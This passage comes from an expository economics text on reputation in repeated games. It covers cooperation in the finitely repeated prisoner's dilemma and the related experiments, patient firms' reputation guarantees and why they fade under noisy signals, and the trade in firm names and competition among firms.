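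If both players have this doubt about each other's payoffs, there is an equilibrium in which they cooperate until the last few rounds. There are also equilibria without lasting cooperation, so lasting cooperation requires each player to expect the other to cooperate.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved the general theorem mentioned earlier, and their method works even for a very unequal plan. In one such plan, Column cooperates in every round, while Row cooperates in odd rounds and defects in even ones. Row averages 1.25 per round and Column 0.25. Suppose each player thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the other is committed to this plan and will defect for ever once either player departs from it.

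With *n* rounds left, following the plan is worth at least 0.025*n* − 0.45 to Column, and departing from it is worth at most 1.5. He therefore accepts his smaller share while more than 78 rounds are left, and Row has even less reason to depart. A one-in-ten doubt can support either an equal division or a five-to-one division, depending on what the doubt is about. A smaller doubt would be enough in a longer game.

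Fudenberg and Maskin show only that an equilibrium with the chosen payoffs exists, while the limit on defection in the tit-for-tat model holds in every sequential equilibrium. Someone who accepts tit-for-tat as the right type therefore gets a firm prediction, but has to defend that choice. Mailath and Samuelson prefer not to restrict the alternative types unduly, and a model that allows only one is about as restrictive as possible.

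The usual reply, which Fudenberg and Maskin also offer, is that some types are more believable than others, and that one can judge an equilibrium by the type it needs. Tit-for-tat does well by this standard because it is a short rule that many people might follow without calculating anything, whereas both players would have to think of the five-to-one plan in the same form. Kreps and colleagues call tit-for-tat simple and natural, and mention that it won a tournament of strategies run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod.

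The tournament is weaker support than it seems. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, argued that cooperation succeeded in Axelrod's best-known simulation because of limits on the strategies allowed. Those limits removed the equilibrium in which everyone defects. In Nachbar's own simulations, which kept the equilibria of the finite game, strategies that exploited cooperation eventually eliminated it, although partial cooperation could last a long time first. Better evidence would come from how people play and whether they expect others to play tit-for-tat.

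### What people do

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andreoni and Miller, 1993) tested the model by changing what participants had reason to believe about their opponents. Each participant made 200 choices. One group, the Partners, played 20 matches of ten rounds, with a new opponent for each match. The Strangers changed opponents after every round, so they could not build a reputation. Two other groups played ten-round matches like the Partners but had a chance of meeting a computer that played tit-for-tat, 50% in one group and 0.1% in the other.

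Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) summarise the results in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Cooperation was highest in the group with the 50% chance and lowest among the Strangers. The Partners and the 0.1% group were in between and did not differ statistically significantly from each other. By the end of the session, in all three groups with ten-round matches, over 60% of participants cooperated in round 1 and over half did so for at least six rounds, but fewer than 10% did in round 10. Among the Strangers, cooperation fell below 30% in the last ten rounds.

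Andreoni and Miller concluded that the responses strongly supported the reputation model. The responses show that people cooperate more when a tit-for-tat opponent is more likely. But a 50% chance of meeting one is much more than a small doubt, and at that chance cooperation would have paid even if no human player imitated tit-for-tat. On the scale used here, defecting on a cooperator earned about 2.67 in this experiment, and cooperating with a defector earned −1.33. Even if every human opponent always defected, someone who cooperated until the other side defected would have expected about 4.3 per match, against 1.3 for defecting throughout.

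The 0.1% group raises the opposite problem, because its members cooperated even though a one-in-a-thousand chance is far too small to make that worthwhile in ten rounds. They must have expected some of the other people in the room to cooperate. Andreoni and Miller call the tendency to cooperate that participants bring with them "homemade altruism". It could serve as *q* in the model, but then the experimenters no longer control the quantity they set out to vary.

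A later experiment fits the model badly. Embrey and colleagues report that in 2015 Cox and others had players move in turn and showed the first mover how the second had behaved in an earlier repeated dilemma. The experimenters wanted to remove the first mover's uncertainty about the second mover's type, and with it the reason to build a reputation, but cooperation went up.

### How cooperation unravels with experience

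If people learn to reason backwards, defection should start earlier as they play more matches. Older experiments disagreed about whether it does. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker had participants play 25 matches of ten rounds. They reported in 1986 that the average round in which people intended to start defecting fell from 9.2 in match 13 to 7.4 in match 25. Among Andreoni and Miller's Partners, the first defection moved later, from before round 2 to after round 5.

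*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) re-analyses data from 340 participants in five earlier experiments and reports a new one. In the new experiment, participants played up to 30 matches of either four or eight rounds. In the "difficult" version, defecting on a cooperator earned 3.5 and cooperating with a defector earned −2.83, on the same scale as before. In the "easy" version, these payoffs were 2 and −1.42.

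Cooperation is worth trying only if a player thinks it likely enough that the opponent will cooperate until somebody defects, rather than defect throughout. One can calculate how likely that must be for each version. Column made the same comparison in the model.

| Payoffs | Rounds per match | Belief needed | Cooperation in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 4 | 0.85 | Falls quickly to about 20% |
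| Difficult | 8 | About 0.4 | Mostly 40–60% |
| Easy | 4 | About 0.4 | Mostly 40–60% |
| Easy | 8 | 0.19 | Rises to nearly 90% |

The two middle rows are evidence against a popular explanation, that people cooperate in longer games because they find it hard to reason backward through so many rounds. Reasoning back through eight rounds takes twice as many steps as through four, yet cooperation started at about the same rate when it required the same belief.

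Embrey and colleagues found that two kinds of learning have opposite effects on average cooperation. Beginners switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, most settle on a threshold strategy, in which they cooperate until a chosen round or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. In matches of eight rounds or more, less than half of all play fitted this description in the first match. By the last match, more than 75% did in all treatments but one. The shift to threshold strategies removes many early defections, so average cooperation can rise.

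Meanwhile, the thresholds move to earlier rounds, because a player who expects the other to defect in round 5 does best to defect in round 4. In the easy eight-round version, when a pair cooperated in round 1, the most common round for the first defection came one round earlier for every ten matches played. Play within a match therefore looks much as Kreps and colleagues would predict, with cooperation first and defection near the end. But the players in their model foresee the breakdown from the start, whereas these participants learned to expect it after opponents defected on them first.

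Cooperation may never finish unravelling. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each participant and used it to simulate 1,000 matches. In the easy eight-round version, round-one cooperation could stay above 80% even after long experience, while in the other three versions cooperation soon fell below 10%. To test whether a minority of unusual types was sustaining cooperation, they also removed the most cooperative participants from the simulated population. Cooperation then unravelled only somewhat faster.

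Such people played a larger role in a longer experiment by Mao and colleagues, which Embrey and colleagues describe. The 94 participants played up to 400 ten-round matches over twenty weekdays. The first defection came earlier in matches as the experiment went on, but cooperation had mostly stabilised by the end of the first week. About 40% of the participants never defected first, even when this lowered their payoffs considerably. With that many conditional cooperators, players would have good reason to think an opponent might be one, and the probability would be much higher than the small one the model starts with.

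## What a patient firm gains from a reputation, and why it fades

The chain store and prisoners' dilemma models both have a known last round, and their results depend heavily on which unusual type the other players suspect. A more general result applies to a firm that expects to meet new customers indefinitely. If the firm is patient and customers see any chance that it is a type that always works hard, it earns nearly as much as if it could publicly commit to working hard, whatever other types customers also suspect.

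Mailath and Samuelson illustrate this with the product-choice game. In each period, a long-lived firm meets a new customer. The firm chooses high or low effort, and the customer, who cannot yet see the effort, chooses a customised or a standard product. The firm's payoff comes first:

| | Customised | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

High effort lowers the firm's payoff by 1 whatever the customer buys, and selling a customised product instead of a standard one raises it by 2. The customer prefers the customised product only if she thinks the chance of high effort is at least one half. If the game lasts one period, the firm chooses low effort, the customer expects this and buys the standard product, and each gets a payoff of 1.

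If the firm could commit to high effort before the customer chose, she would buy the customised product and the firm would get 2. Economists call this the firm's Stackelberg payoff, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm moves first and the others respond.

If the game repeats forever, the firm can earn a payoff of 2 even when customers are certain that it is normal. (Payoffs in this section are averages per period, weighted by the discount factor.) Suppose customers buy the customised product until they see low effort, and the standard one from then on. A firm with a discount factor of at least one half then does best to choose high effort in every period. But low effort and standard purchases in every period are also an equilibrium, with a payoff of 1, and other equilibria give a patient firm every payoff in between.

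A small doubt about a patient firm's type eliminates the equilibria in which the firm gets a low payoff. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) assumed that customers assign positive probability to a commitment type, which always takes the action the normal type would most like to commit to. They proved that the normal type's payoff in any Nash equilibrium then has a lower bound that approaches the Stackelberg payoff as the discount factor approaches 1.

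### Counting the surprises

Suppose customers can see exactly how hard the firm worked in earlier periods, and initially believe there is a 0.01 probability that it is the committed type. A normal firm can imitate that type by choosing high effort in every period. It then gets 2 from each customer who buys the customised product and 0 from each one who buys the standard product.

A customer buys the standard product only if she thinks the chance of high effort is at most one half. If the firm then works hard, the next customer takes the old belief that the firm is committed and divides it by that chance, so the belief at least doubles. Dalkıran and Yüksel (2016), in *Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games*, use this step to explain the result for the same game.

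Six such surprises raise the belief from 0.01 to at least 0.64. Customers then expect high effort to be more likely than not, even if only the committed type would choose it, so every later customer buys the customised product. The surprises need not come early or in a row, but there can never be more than six, because the belief doesn't fall between them as long as the firm keeps working hard.

The worst case for the firm is six surprises at the start, when payoffs count most. Imitation then earns it 2δ⁶, which is about 1.88 with a discount factor of 0.99 and 1.06 with a factor of 0.9. The firm must earn at least this much in any equilibrium, because otherwise it would switch to imitation. With a factor of 0.99, permanent low effort is therefore no longer an equilibrium. Customers who expected low effort from a normal firm would take the first high effort as proof of commitment, so the firm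 would gain by exerting high effort.

The maximum number of surprises depends on the prior but not on the discount factor, so a patient enough firm can ignore their cost. The maximum is nine when the prior is one in a thousand and nineteen when it is one in a million. The same numbers of towns were exposed in the chain-store example with *b* at 1/2, for the same reason.

As with the chain store, frequent encounters help the firm. A firm with a discount factor of 0.9 per year and one customer a month has a monthly discount factor of about 0.991. With a prior of 0.01, this guarantees it a payoff of about 1.90.

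Customers may also suspect that the firm works hard only in even-numbered periods, or that it will stop after a certain date. Such suspicions can affect when the surprises occur, but they cannot raise the maximum number of surprises, because the only prior used to calculate it is the one for the type that always works hard. The tit-for-tat result, by contrast, came from a model with a single unusual type. Customers must still give some probability to the type that always works hard. Mailath accepts that this is natural in some settings and not in others, and he would like a model that explains where such types come from.

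If there are only two types and nobody randomises, a single surprise is enough. Either the normal firm always works hard, or there is a first period in which customers expect it not to. If it works hard in that period, customers conclude that it is the committed type. Mailath shows that its payoff is then at least 2δ, or 1.8 with a discount factor of 0.9. A firm that randomises may need more surprises because it may reveal its type gradually.

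### When customers see only noisy signals

Customers usually see how a product turned out but not how hard the firm worked. Suppose a good signal follows high effort two times in three and low effort one time in three. High effort no longer proves anything, and bad luck can lower customers' belief that the firm is the type that always works hard, even when it is, so counting surprises does not work.

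Fudenberg and Levine extended their result to noisy signals in 1992, with a technically demanding proof. Gossner (2011), in *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation*, found an easier way by using relative entropy, which measures how wrong a forecast is. If *p*(*x*) is the true probability of signal *x* and *q*(*x*) is the forecast, the relative entropy is

d(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) log [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)]

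where the sum covers all possible signals and the logarithm is natural. It is zero for a correct forecast and positive for any other.

If a firm always works hard, customers' initial forecast gives any sequence of signals at least μ times its true probability, because they give probability μ to the committed type. The ratio of true to forecast probability inside the logarithm is therefore at most 1/μ, so the relative entropy of the whole forecast is at most −log μ. For a prior of 0.01, this limit is about 4.6, however long the sequence is.

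The error in forecasting a sequence also equals the sum of the expected errors in forecasting each signal from the ones before it. Customers' expected errors therefore add up to at most 4.6, however many periods there are.

A customer buys the standard product only if she thinks the chance of high effort is one half or less, so each such purchase uses up some of this budget. If she can see effort exactly, the error from each purchase is at least log 2, or about 0.69. The budget covers 6.6 errors of that size, which matches the earlier limit of six because the number of surprises must be a whole number.

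With the noisy signals, a customer who thinks high and low effort equally likely forecasts a good signal with probability 1/2. If the firm exerts high effort, the true probability is 2/3, so the forecast error, measured by relative entropy, is only about 0.057. The limit on total error therefore allows about 81 periods in which customers buy the standard product even though the firm is exerting high effort.

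The last step converts errors into payoffs. No period has a weight of more than 1 − δ in the firm's average payoff, so the weighted average of customers' errors is at most

ε = −(1 − δ) log μ

If *d* is the smallest error at which a customer buys the standard product, the firm's payoff in any Nash equilibrium is at least 2(1 − ε/*d*), as long as ε is below *d*. With a prior of 0.01, the results are:

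| What customers see | Discount factor | ε | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort itself | 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Effort itself | 0.99 | 0.046 | 1.87 |
| Signals right two times in three | 0.99 | 0.046 | 0.37 |
| Signals right two times in three | 0.999 | 0.0046 | 1.84 |

The firm can always get at least 1 by never making an effort, so guarantees of 0.67 and 0.37 add nothing. When customers see effort itself, counting surprises gives slightly better guarantees than the entropy formula, which allows for 6.6 surprises and weights each as if it happened in the first period. But the entropy formula also covers noisy signals. With these signals and this prior, its guarantee exceeds 1 only if the discount factor is above about 0.994, compared with about 0.89 when customers see effort and one counts surprises.

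Noise thus makes a reputation slower to build but more valuable compared with having none. If customers are certain that the firm is normal and can see its effort, the threat of losing their business can secure the firm a payoff of 2. If they see only signals that are right two times in three, no such threat works, and Mailath and Samuelson note that the only equilibrium outcome is low effort in every period, with a payoff of 1.

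The reason is that customers would also punish a hard-working firm for bad luck. High effort costs the firm 1 and raises the chance of a good signal by one third, so a bad signal would have to cost it 3 in lost business to make the effort worthwhile. But a firm that always works hard still produces a bad signal one time in three, so it would lose an average of 1 per period, which is all it could gain from customers' trust. A one-in-a-hundred doubt about its type, together with a discount factor of 0.999, guarantees it 1.84 instead.

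The firm could do even better with a reputation for working hard only most of the time. A firm known to work hard two thirds of the time, at random, would still sell the customised product and would average 2.33. As the share of high effort falls towards one half, the payoff approaches 2.5. But customers take longer to distinguish such a type from one they would not trust. If they see effort itself and give the two-thirds type a prior of 0.01, imitating it guarantees the firm an average of only 0.71 with a discount factor of 0.99, though 2.17 with a factor of 0.999. Imitating the type that always works hard guarantees 1.87 and 1.99 respectively.

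### What customers get

The guarantee applies to the firm's payoff, and customers may do much worse. Li and Pei (2021), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, give a formula for the minimum share of the time that a patient firm must work hard in equilibrium if customers can see its past effort. With the payoffs used here, that minimum is one third, again weighting earlier periods more heavily.

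In the equilibrium with the least effort, the firm works hard with probability one half during two thirds of the game. Customers are then just willing to buy the customised product, and the firm's average payoff is 2.5. In the remaining third, the firm makes no effort, customers buy the standard product, and the firm gets 1. Its overall average is 2, the same as it would earn by always working hard. Customers average about 1.33, compared with 3 from a firm that always works hard and 1 from one that never does.

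Li and Pei reach the surprising conclusion that taxing the customised product, or subsidising the standard one, raises how often a patient firm must work hard. Customers then demand a higher chance of high effort before they choose the customised product, and the firm still needs enough customised sales to earn its guaranteed payoff. If customers required a chance of three quarters, the firm would have to work hard at least 60% of the time.

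### Why the reputation fades

If customers can see effort, a normal firm can keep its reputation forever by always acting as the committed type would, since a single lapse would reveal that it is normal. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) proved that if customers see only noisy signals of effort, their belief that a normal firm is the committed type falls to zero in the long run, with probability 1, in every Nash equilibrium.

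The argument is simplest if the firm's behaviour depends only on its current reputation. If customers are sure that a normal firm will work hard in some period, they expect both types to be equally likely to produce a good signal. The signal therefore cannot change their belief, and they will treat the firm the same way afterwards whether the signal is good or bad, so a normal firm has no reason to work hard. A normal firm must therefore have some chance of shirking in every period. Customers keep learning a little about the firm's type from the signals, and over time they learn it completely.

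The general proof allows the firm's behaviour to depend on the whole history. If customers remained in doubt forever, they would have to expect both types to behave the same way, because otherwise the signals would eventually reveal the firm's type. They would then buy the customised product whatever the next signals were. The firm would eventually realise this and stop making the effort, so customers would have been wrong to expect the same behaviour from both types.

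Single lapses go unpunished because each has little effect. Suppose a normal firm works hard 90% of the time, customers know this, and signals are right two times in three. If customers start with a belief of 0.50 that the firm is committed, a bad signal lowers it to 0.48 and a good one raises it to 0.51. High effort raises the chance of a good signal from one third to two thirds, so it improves the expected belief by only about 0.01. But over time a normal firm's record will contain slightly more bad signals than a committed firm's would, and the odds that it is committed will fall by a factor of ten about every 940 periods on average.

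Cripps and colleagues' result requires that every signal can occur with either level of effort and that customers could infer any constant level of effort from a long enough record. It also applies only to reputations for behaviour that would not otherwise be in the firm's interest. A reputation for working hard exactly half the time can last, because customers are then indifferent between the two products and can choose so that the firm is indifferent too. If signals are right nine times in ten and the discount factor is 0.9, customers could always buy the customised product after a good signal but only 31% of the time after a bad one. The firm is then willing to work hard half the time, and customers never find out whether it is the normal type or a type committed to doing so.

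### How a high payoff and a fading reputation fit together

The two results are compatible, even though one guarantees the normal firm nearly the payoff of a committed firm and the other shows that customers eventually learn it is not committed. The guarantee concerns the firm's payoff as calculated at the start of the game and, for a given prior, holds if the firm is patient enough. Cripps and colleagues keep both the prior and the discount factor fixed and look at what happens in the distant future.

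With a discount factor of 0.999, periods after the first 5,000 carry less than 1% of the weight in the firm's payoff as calculated at the start. A reputation that lasts that long therefore provides almost its full value even if it then disappears. Mailath and Samuelson describe equilibria in which signals are right two times in three and the firm's payoff is above 1.75, yet the game almost certainly ends in permanent low effort and standard purchases.

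The guarantee also holds at any later point, with the current belief in place of the prior. With these signals and a discount factor of 0.999, a belief of one in a million still guarantees the firm 1.51 from then on. The guarantee drops to 1, which the firm could get without any reputation, only when the belief has fallen to about one in two trillion. For a less patient firm with a discount factor of 0.99, this happens much earlier, when the belief falls to about 0.06.

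The firm could prevent the decline by always working hard, since customers would then keep buying the customised product. But as Mailath explains, it profits from depleting its reputation by sometimes choosing low effort and getting 3 instead of 2. The guarantee holds because the firm could imitate the committed type for ever, even though it does not want to.

It is less clear how long this takes. Li and Pei point out that the original result does not give the speed at which customers learn or describe what players do in the meantime. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004), the follow-up, partly answers the question. Mailath reports that for any small probability there is a date after which, in every equilibrium, a normal firm's reputation has almost certainly fallen below that probability for good. That date may be very far off.

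Other people may care about such distant periods even if the firm doesn't. Cripps and colleagues note that an economist studying an existing market often does not know how old the relationships in it are, and that a policymaker may care about later customers as much as earlier ones. Customers may also care about when they arrive. In the example above, late customers get 1 instead of up to 3 because the firm has stopped making an effort.

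Cripps and colleagues conclude that a model of lasting reputations needs something that keeps renewing customers' uncertainty about the firm, such as a chance that it has a new owner. Reputations can also last in a model where customers see effort perfectly, but Mailath and Samuelson are uncomfortable relying on equilibria that have no counterpart when monitoring is noisy.

News unrelated to the firm's effort can also reveal its type. Mailath and Samuelson describe a 2013 analysis by Hu in which customers see effort exactly but also receive a public signal about the firm's type in every period. A very patient firm can still have a reputation, even though customers will learn its type long before most of its payoffs arrive. Whenever they stop expecting high effort, the firm can surprise them by exerting it, and their belief that it is committed jumps up again. There is no limit on how many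 times the firm can do this, but it can't do it too often.

How much a reputation is worth depends on how accurate the news about the firm's type is. If each signal is right 60% of the time, the formula guarantees a very patient firm about 1.77. At 70%, the guarantee is only 1.02, and above about 78% it disappears. Dilmé and Kolb found a similar conflict between news and reputation in the chain-store game, where the cost of fighting an entrant determined which was stronger.

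### If nobody buys

In the product-choice game, even a customer who buys the standard product produces evidence about the firm's effort. Without that, the firm may be unable to build a reputation at all. Mailath and Samuelson show this with the purchase game, in which each customer first decides whether to buy, and the firm chooses its effort only if she does:

| | Firm | Customer |
|---|---|---|
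| Customer does not buy | 0 | 0 |
| Customer buys, high effort | 1 | 1 |
| Customer buys, low effort | 2 | −1 |

A customer buys only if she thinks the chance of high effort is at least one half. If the firm could commit to high effort, customers would buy and it would get 1 in every period. But Mailath and Samuelson report an equilibrium in which the firm gets 0, even though customers give some probability to a type that always chooses high effort.

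Suppose customers think there is a 60% chance that the firm never makes an effort, a 1% chance that it always does, and a 39% chance that it is normal. The first customer will not buy even if she expects a normal firm to work hard, because the total chance of high effort is only 40%. The second customer has the same information, so she doesn't buy either, and neither does anyone after her. Even a normal, extremely patient firm therefore never gets a chance to show high effort.

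With the same beliefs in the product-choice game, the first customer would buy the standard product, the firm could work hard anyway, and the next customer would know that the firm was not the type that never makes an effort. Levine and Fudenberg had already noted that their result needs modification when the players do not move simultaneously, because other players may then be unable to tell some of the long-lived player's strategies apart. If no one buys, for example, customers cannot see whether the firm would have worked hard.

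The chain-store game has the same feature, since entrants learn nothing about the monopolist when they stay out. That suits the monopolist, which wants them to stay out, but a seller needs customers to buy before they can learn about it.

### An opponent who also looks ahead

The guarantee also depends on each customer buying only once, because such a customer needs to know only what the firm will do today. A customer who will deal with the firm again must also consider how it would react if she changed her own behaviour, and the firm's past conduct may provide no evidence about that.

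Mailath and Samuelson adapt an example from the economist Klaus Schmidt. Row and Column play the following game in every round, see each other's past moves exactly, and are both patient. Row's payoff comes first, and one of her payoffs, which can vary in the original, is set at −7 here:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | −7, 9 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

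Row would like to commit to top, since Column's best response is left, which gives both players 10. Column thinks there is an 80% chance that she is normal, a 10% chance that she always plays top, and a 10% chance that she is an "enforcement" type. The enforcement type plays top as long as Column alternates between left and right, but switches to bottom forever if he stops.

In one equilibrium, Row always plays top and Column alternates, averaging about 9.5 per round. If he played left every time, he would get 10 per round from a normal Row or from one who always plays top, but at most 1 from the enforcement type. His expected payoff would be about 9.1, so he keeps alternating. Row averages only 1.5, because she gets 10 in one round and −7 in the next. She keeps playing top because if she ever played bottom, Column would conclude that she was normal, and both would end up with 1 per round.

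Column is certain that Row will play top in the next round and in every later round in which Column keeps to the pattern. He still does not play his best response to top, because he cannot rule out that Row is the enforcement type. Row cannot reassure him by playing top again, since the enforcement type would do the same. Column's belief about Row's type therefore never changes, however long they play and however patient Row is.

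A series of short-lived Columns would all play left, since none of them would still be playing when the punishment came. If Column considered only the normal type and the type that always plays top, this equilibrium would also break down, and Row's reputation would protect her again. In this example, the probability of the enforcement type must be more than about 5.6% to deter Column from playing left every time. Adding a type could not weaken the firm's guarantee in the product-choice game, but here it makes Row lose most of her payoff.

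A long-lived opponent may therefore need to know a player's type as well as its action, so Wolitzky's point that a player need only convince others of what it will do, and not that it is committed to doing it, no longer applies. The problem can arise even without an enforcement type. Mailath mentions examples with only a normal type and the usual commitment type, in which the opponent fears punishment from the normal type.

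Schmidt found one class of games in which a reputation still works. In these games, the action a player would like to commit to holds the opponent to her minmax payoff, the least she can be made to accept if she responds as well as she can. A worse response would give her less than this minimum if the player kept to the action, and no equilibrium can give her so little. So if she chooses a worse response, she must expect the player to do something else before long. If the player doesn't, she is surprised, and the number of surprises is again limited.

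The chain-store game belongs to Schmidt's class. A monopolist that always fights leaves an entrant with at most 0, which the entrant can always get by staying out, so no punishment can make it worse off. The product-choice game does not belong, because high effort gives a customer up to 3 and the firm could hold her to 1, so a regular customer has something to lose. Even in Schmidt's class, the player with the reputation must be far more patient than the opponent.

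The noise that makes a firm's reputation fade can also help here. If players see each other's moves only imperfectly, accidents sometimes trigger a punishment even when nobody has departed from the expected pattern, so the opponent gradually learns how the other player reacts. Mailath reports that, with enough commitment types, a sufficiently patient player is then again guaranteed at least the Stackelberg payoff, though the reputation is still temporary.

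The results are weakest when both sides are equally patient. Mailath and Samuelson think this is unavoidable, because the two players usually cannot both get their Stackelberg payoffs in the same game. A theorem that guarantees one player that payoff must therefore rely on some difference between them, such as that player's greater patience or the other's uncertainty about that player's type.

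## Inept firms, honest mechanics and the wish not to look bad

The guarantee for a patient firm depends on customers thinking that it might be a type that always works hard. In many trades, customers instead worry that the firm is no good. Mailath and Samuelson (2001) modeled this worry in *Who Wants a Good Reputation?*. An inept firm can only exert low effort. A competent firm chooses between high and low effort, and low effort pays better in the short run. Customers see noisy results, and no firm is the type that always works hard.

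A competent firm in this model works to separate itself from the inept type. In *Your Reputation Is Who You're Not, Not Who You'd Like To Be* (1998), Mailath and Samuelson contrasted this with the usual models, in which a normal firm pools with a committed type because it wants customers to think it is that type. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, points out that the contrast does not hold with more than two types, because the same effort can separate a firm from worse ones and pool it with better ones.

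### Why a trusted firm stops trying

Suppose high effort gives a good result 80% of the time and low effort 40% of the time. Customers pay in advance, and a good result is worth 1 to them and a bad one nothing. If they expect competent firms to work hard, they pay 0.4 for a firm they are sure is inept, 0.8 for one they are sure is competent, and something in between if they are unsure. The firm's reputation is the probability they give to its being competent, and Bayes' rule moves it as follows:

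| Reputation | After a good result | After a bad result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.003 | 0.016 |
| 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.250 | 0.417 |
| 0.90 | 0.947 | 0.750 | 0.197 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.971 | 0.024 |

Effort raises the chance of a good result by 0.4, and the result affects the price most when customers are unsure of the firm's type. At a reputation of 0.5, working hard raises the expected price in the next period by about 0.067. At 0.99 the increase is only 0.004, because customers attribute a bad result to bad luck. The effect carries over into later periods, but further good results soon outweigh it.

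A competent firm that always worked hard would eventually build a reputation so high that further effort was not worth the cost. It would then stop working hard, and customers would foresee this. Suppose they expected every competent firm to stop at a reputation of 0.99. They would then pay a firm with that reputation only 0.4, the same as an inept one, so a firm just below 0.99 would gain nothing by improving its reputation and would stop too. The same reasoning applies to each lower reputation. Wolitzky reports that if firms never change type and nobody randomises, a competent firm makes no effort in any equilibrium, even at the start.

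This result is harsher than the disappearance of reputations under noisy monitoring, where a patient firm could profit from its reputation for a long time before losing it. Wolitzky explains why by comparing the model with Bengt Holmström's 1982 model of careers, in which a worker does not know his own ability and employers infer it from his output. If ability and luck vary equally, an extra unit of output in the first year raises the next year's wage by half a unit, but in the hundredth year by only about a hundredth of a unit. Effort therefore fades in Holmström's model too. But an able worker who has stopped trying still produces more than a less able one, so a reputation for ability keeps its value and young workers try hard to get one. A competent firm that has stopped trying is no better than an inept firm, so once customers expect it to stop, its reputation is worth nothing and it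 has no reason to try in the first place.

Mailath and Samuelson's remedy is to replace the firm's owner occasionally. Suppose there is a 5% chance in each period that a new owner takes over without customers noticing, and half of all new owners are competent. However many good results customers have seen, they must allow for a recent change, so the firm's reputation can never rise above about 0.95. A bad result at that level lowers it to 0.85. Effort there adds about 0.016 to the next price, four times as much as at 0.99 without replacement. Even after an endless run of bad results, the firm's reputation stays above about 0.04.

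Wolitzky's general result is that, for any chance of replacement strictly between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which competent firms always work hard, provided that the cost of effort is low enough. There is also an equilibrium in which they never work hard, because customers then can't learn from results which firms are competent. Replacement must not happen too often. If a new owner arrived in every period, customers couldn't use past results to judge the current owner, and no firm would work hard.

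### Who buys a good name

The new owner in this calculation arrives by chance. In *Who Wants a Good Reputation?*, potential entrants compete to take over the reputation of a firm that leaves, as when somebody buys a restaurant and keeps the sign. Mailath and Samuelson found that a competent entrant is most likely to buy an average reputation, which it hopes to build into a good one. Inept entrants do better with a low reputation or with a high one, which they then run down.

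The figures above suggest why. A competent firm that starts at 0.5 and works hard needs about fourteen periods, on average, to reach 0.99. Buying a name at 0.99 saves it those periods, but an inept firm can get such a name only by buying it. If customers don't suspect the sale, an inept owner takes about twelve periods to bring the name down to 0.5, and customers overpay throughout. An average name is worth less to an inept firm, which will soon spoil it. A very low name is unattractive to a competent firm because a few good results will hardly change customers' minds.

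A spotless twenty-year record is strong evidence about the people who ran the business then, but weaker evidence about whoever runs it now. Suppose a customer was 95% sure last year that a firm was competent, and there is a 10% chance that it has been sold since. If three in four buyers of good names are inept, she should now be about 88% sure. The better the name, the more reason she has to ask whether the firm has been sold, because the best names are among those that inept buyers want.

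Tadelis (2001), in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, reached a similar conclusion about sorting. In his model, more able owners cannot outbid less able ones for good reputations, so a good name does not reliably end up with a good owner. He also found that the trade in names can improve incentives. An owner close to retirement normally has little reason to protect a reputation, but one who can sell the name has as much reason to work as a young owner.

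### Competition and the disappointed customer

Unseen replacement is a somewhat artificial way to keep customers in doubt. Good restaurants often keep up their standards for years under the same cook, although nobody doubts that the cook is good. Hörner (2002), in *Reputation and Competition*, argued that competition can give firms the incentive to keep up their standards. A monopolist whose customers are nearly certain of its competence loses almost nothing after a bad result. But a customer with a choice of firms compares them, so even a firm with an excellent reputation can lose her.

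In Hörner's model many firms serve many customers, and some of the firms are inept. Customers pay in advance, know only their own past results, and can switch firms freely. He looks for equilibria in which competent firms always work hard and all firms in business charge the same price in a given period. He proves that in such an equilibrium customers leave a firm after a single bad result, so the only firms still trading are those that have never had one.

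With the success rates used above and equal numbers of competent and inept firms at the start, ten good results in a row put the odds that a firm is competent at 1,024 to 1. If the next result is bad, the odds fall to 341 to 1, a probability of 0.997. Rivals with eleven good results in a row are at 2,048 to 1 and charge the same, so all the firm's customers switch to them at once. That threat can keep competent firms making an effort, however good their reputation.

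This harms competent firms that have bad luck. Out of 1,000 competent and 1,000 inept firms, about 107 competent ones survive ten periods, and probably none of the inept ones do. In the next period, about 21 of those 107 will have a bad result and close, even though hardly any inept firms are left to weed out.

In the equilibrium Hörner studies, prices start very low, which keeps out firms that plan to take the money and disappear, and rise as a firm's record gets longer. At each point the price is only just high enough to make effort worthwhile. A firm that has disappointed its customers therefore can't win them back by charging less, because they would conclude that it won't bother to work. Hörner notes that the model also has equilibria in which customers stay after a bad result if the price falls enough.

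The argument's weak point is its assumption that customers can switch firms freely. In the example, the customer leaves for an expected improvement of about 0.001 per period, which even a slight inconvenience could outweigh. Hörner acknowledges in an earlier version, *Reputation and competition* (1999), that his argument breaks down when switching is costly. As beliefs approach certainty, customers eventually stay even after the worst possible result, so a firm with a long enough record can survive a lapse.

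### Good news and bad news

A firm in these models is competent or inept from the day it opens. In *Reputation for Quality*, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2013) instead let the firm shape its product's quality over time by investing in it or neglecting it. The firm's reputation is the market's belief about that quality. Quality lasts until a shock arrives at a random moment and makes it obsolete, and the new quality is high if the firm is investing at the time. A restaurant's meals would then depend on its past investments rather than on how hard the cook tries tonight.

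This stops the unravelling. An investment in lasting quality brings in money later even if customers think that the firm has stopped investing, whereas the effort of Mailath and Samuelson's firm pays only if customers expect more effort to follow. The firm invests when

λΔ(*x*) > *c*

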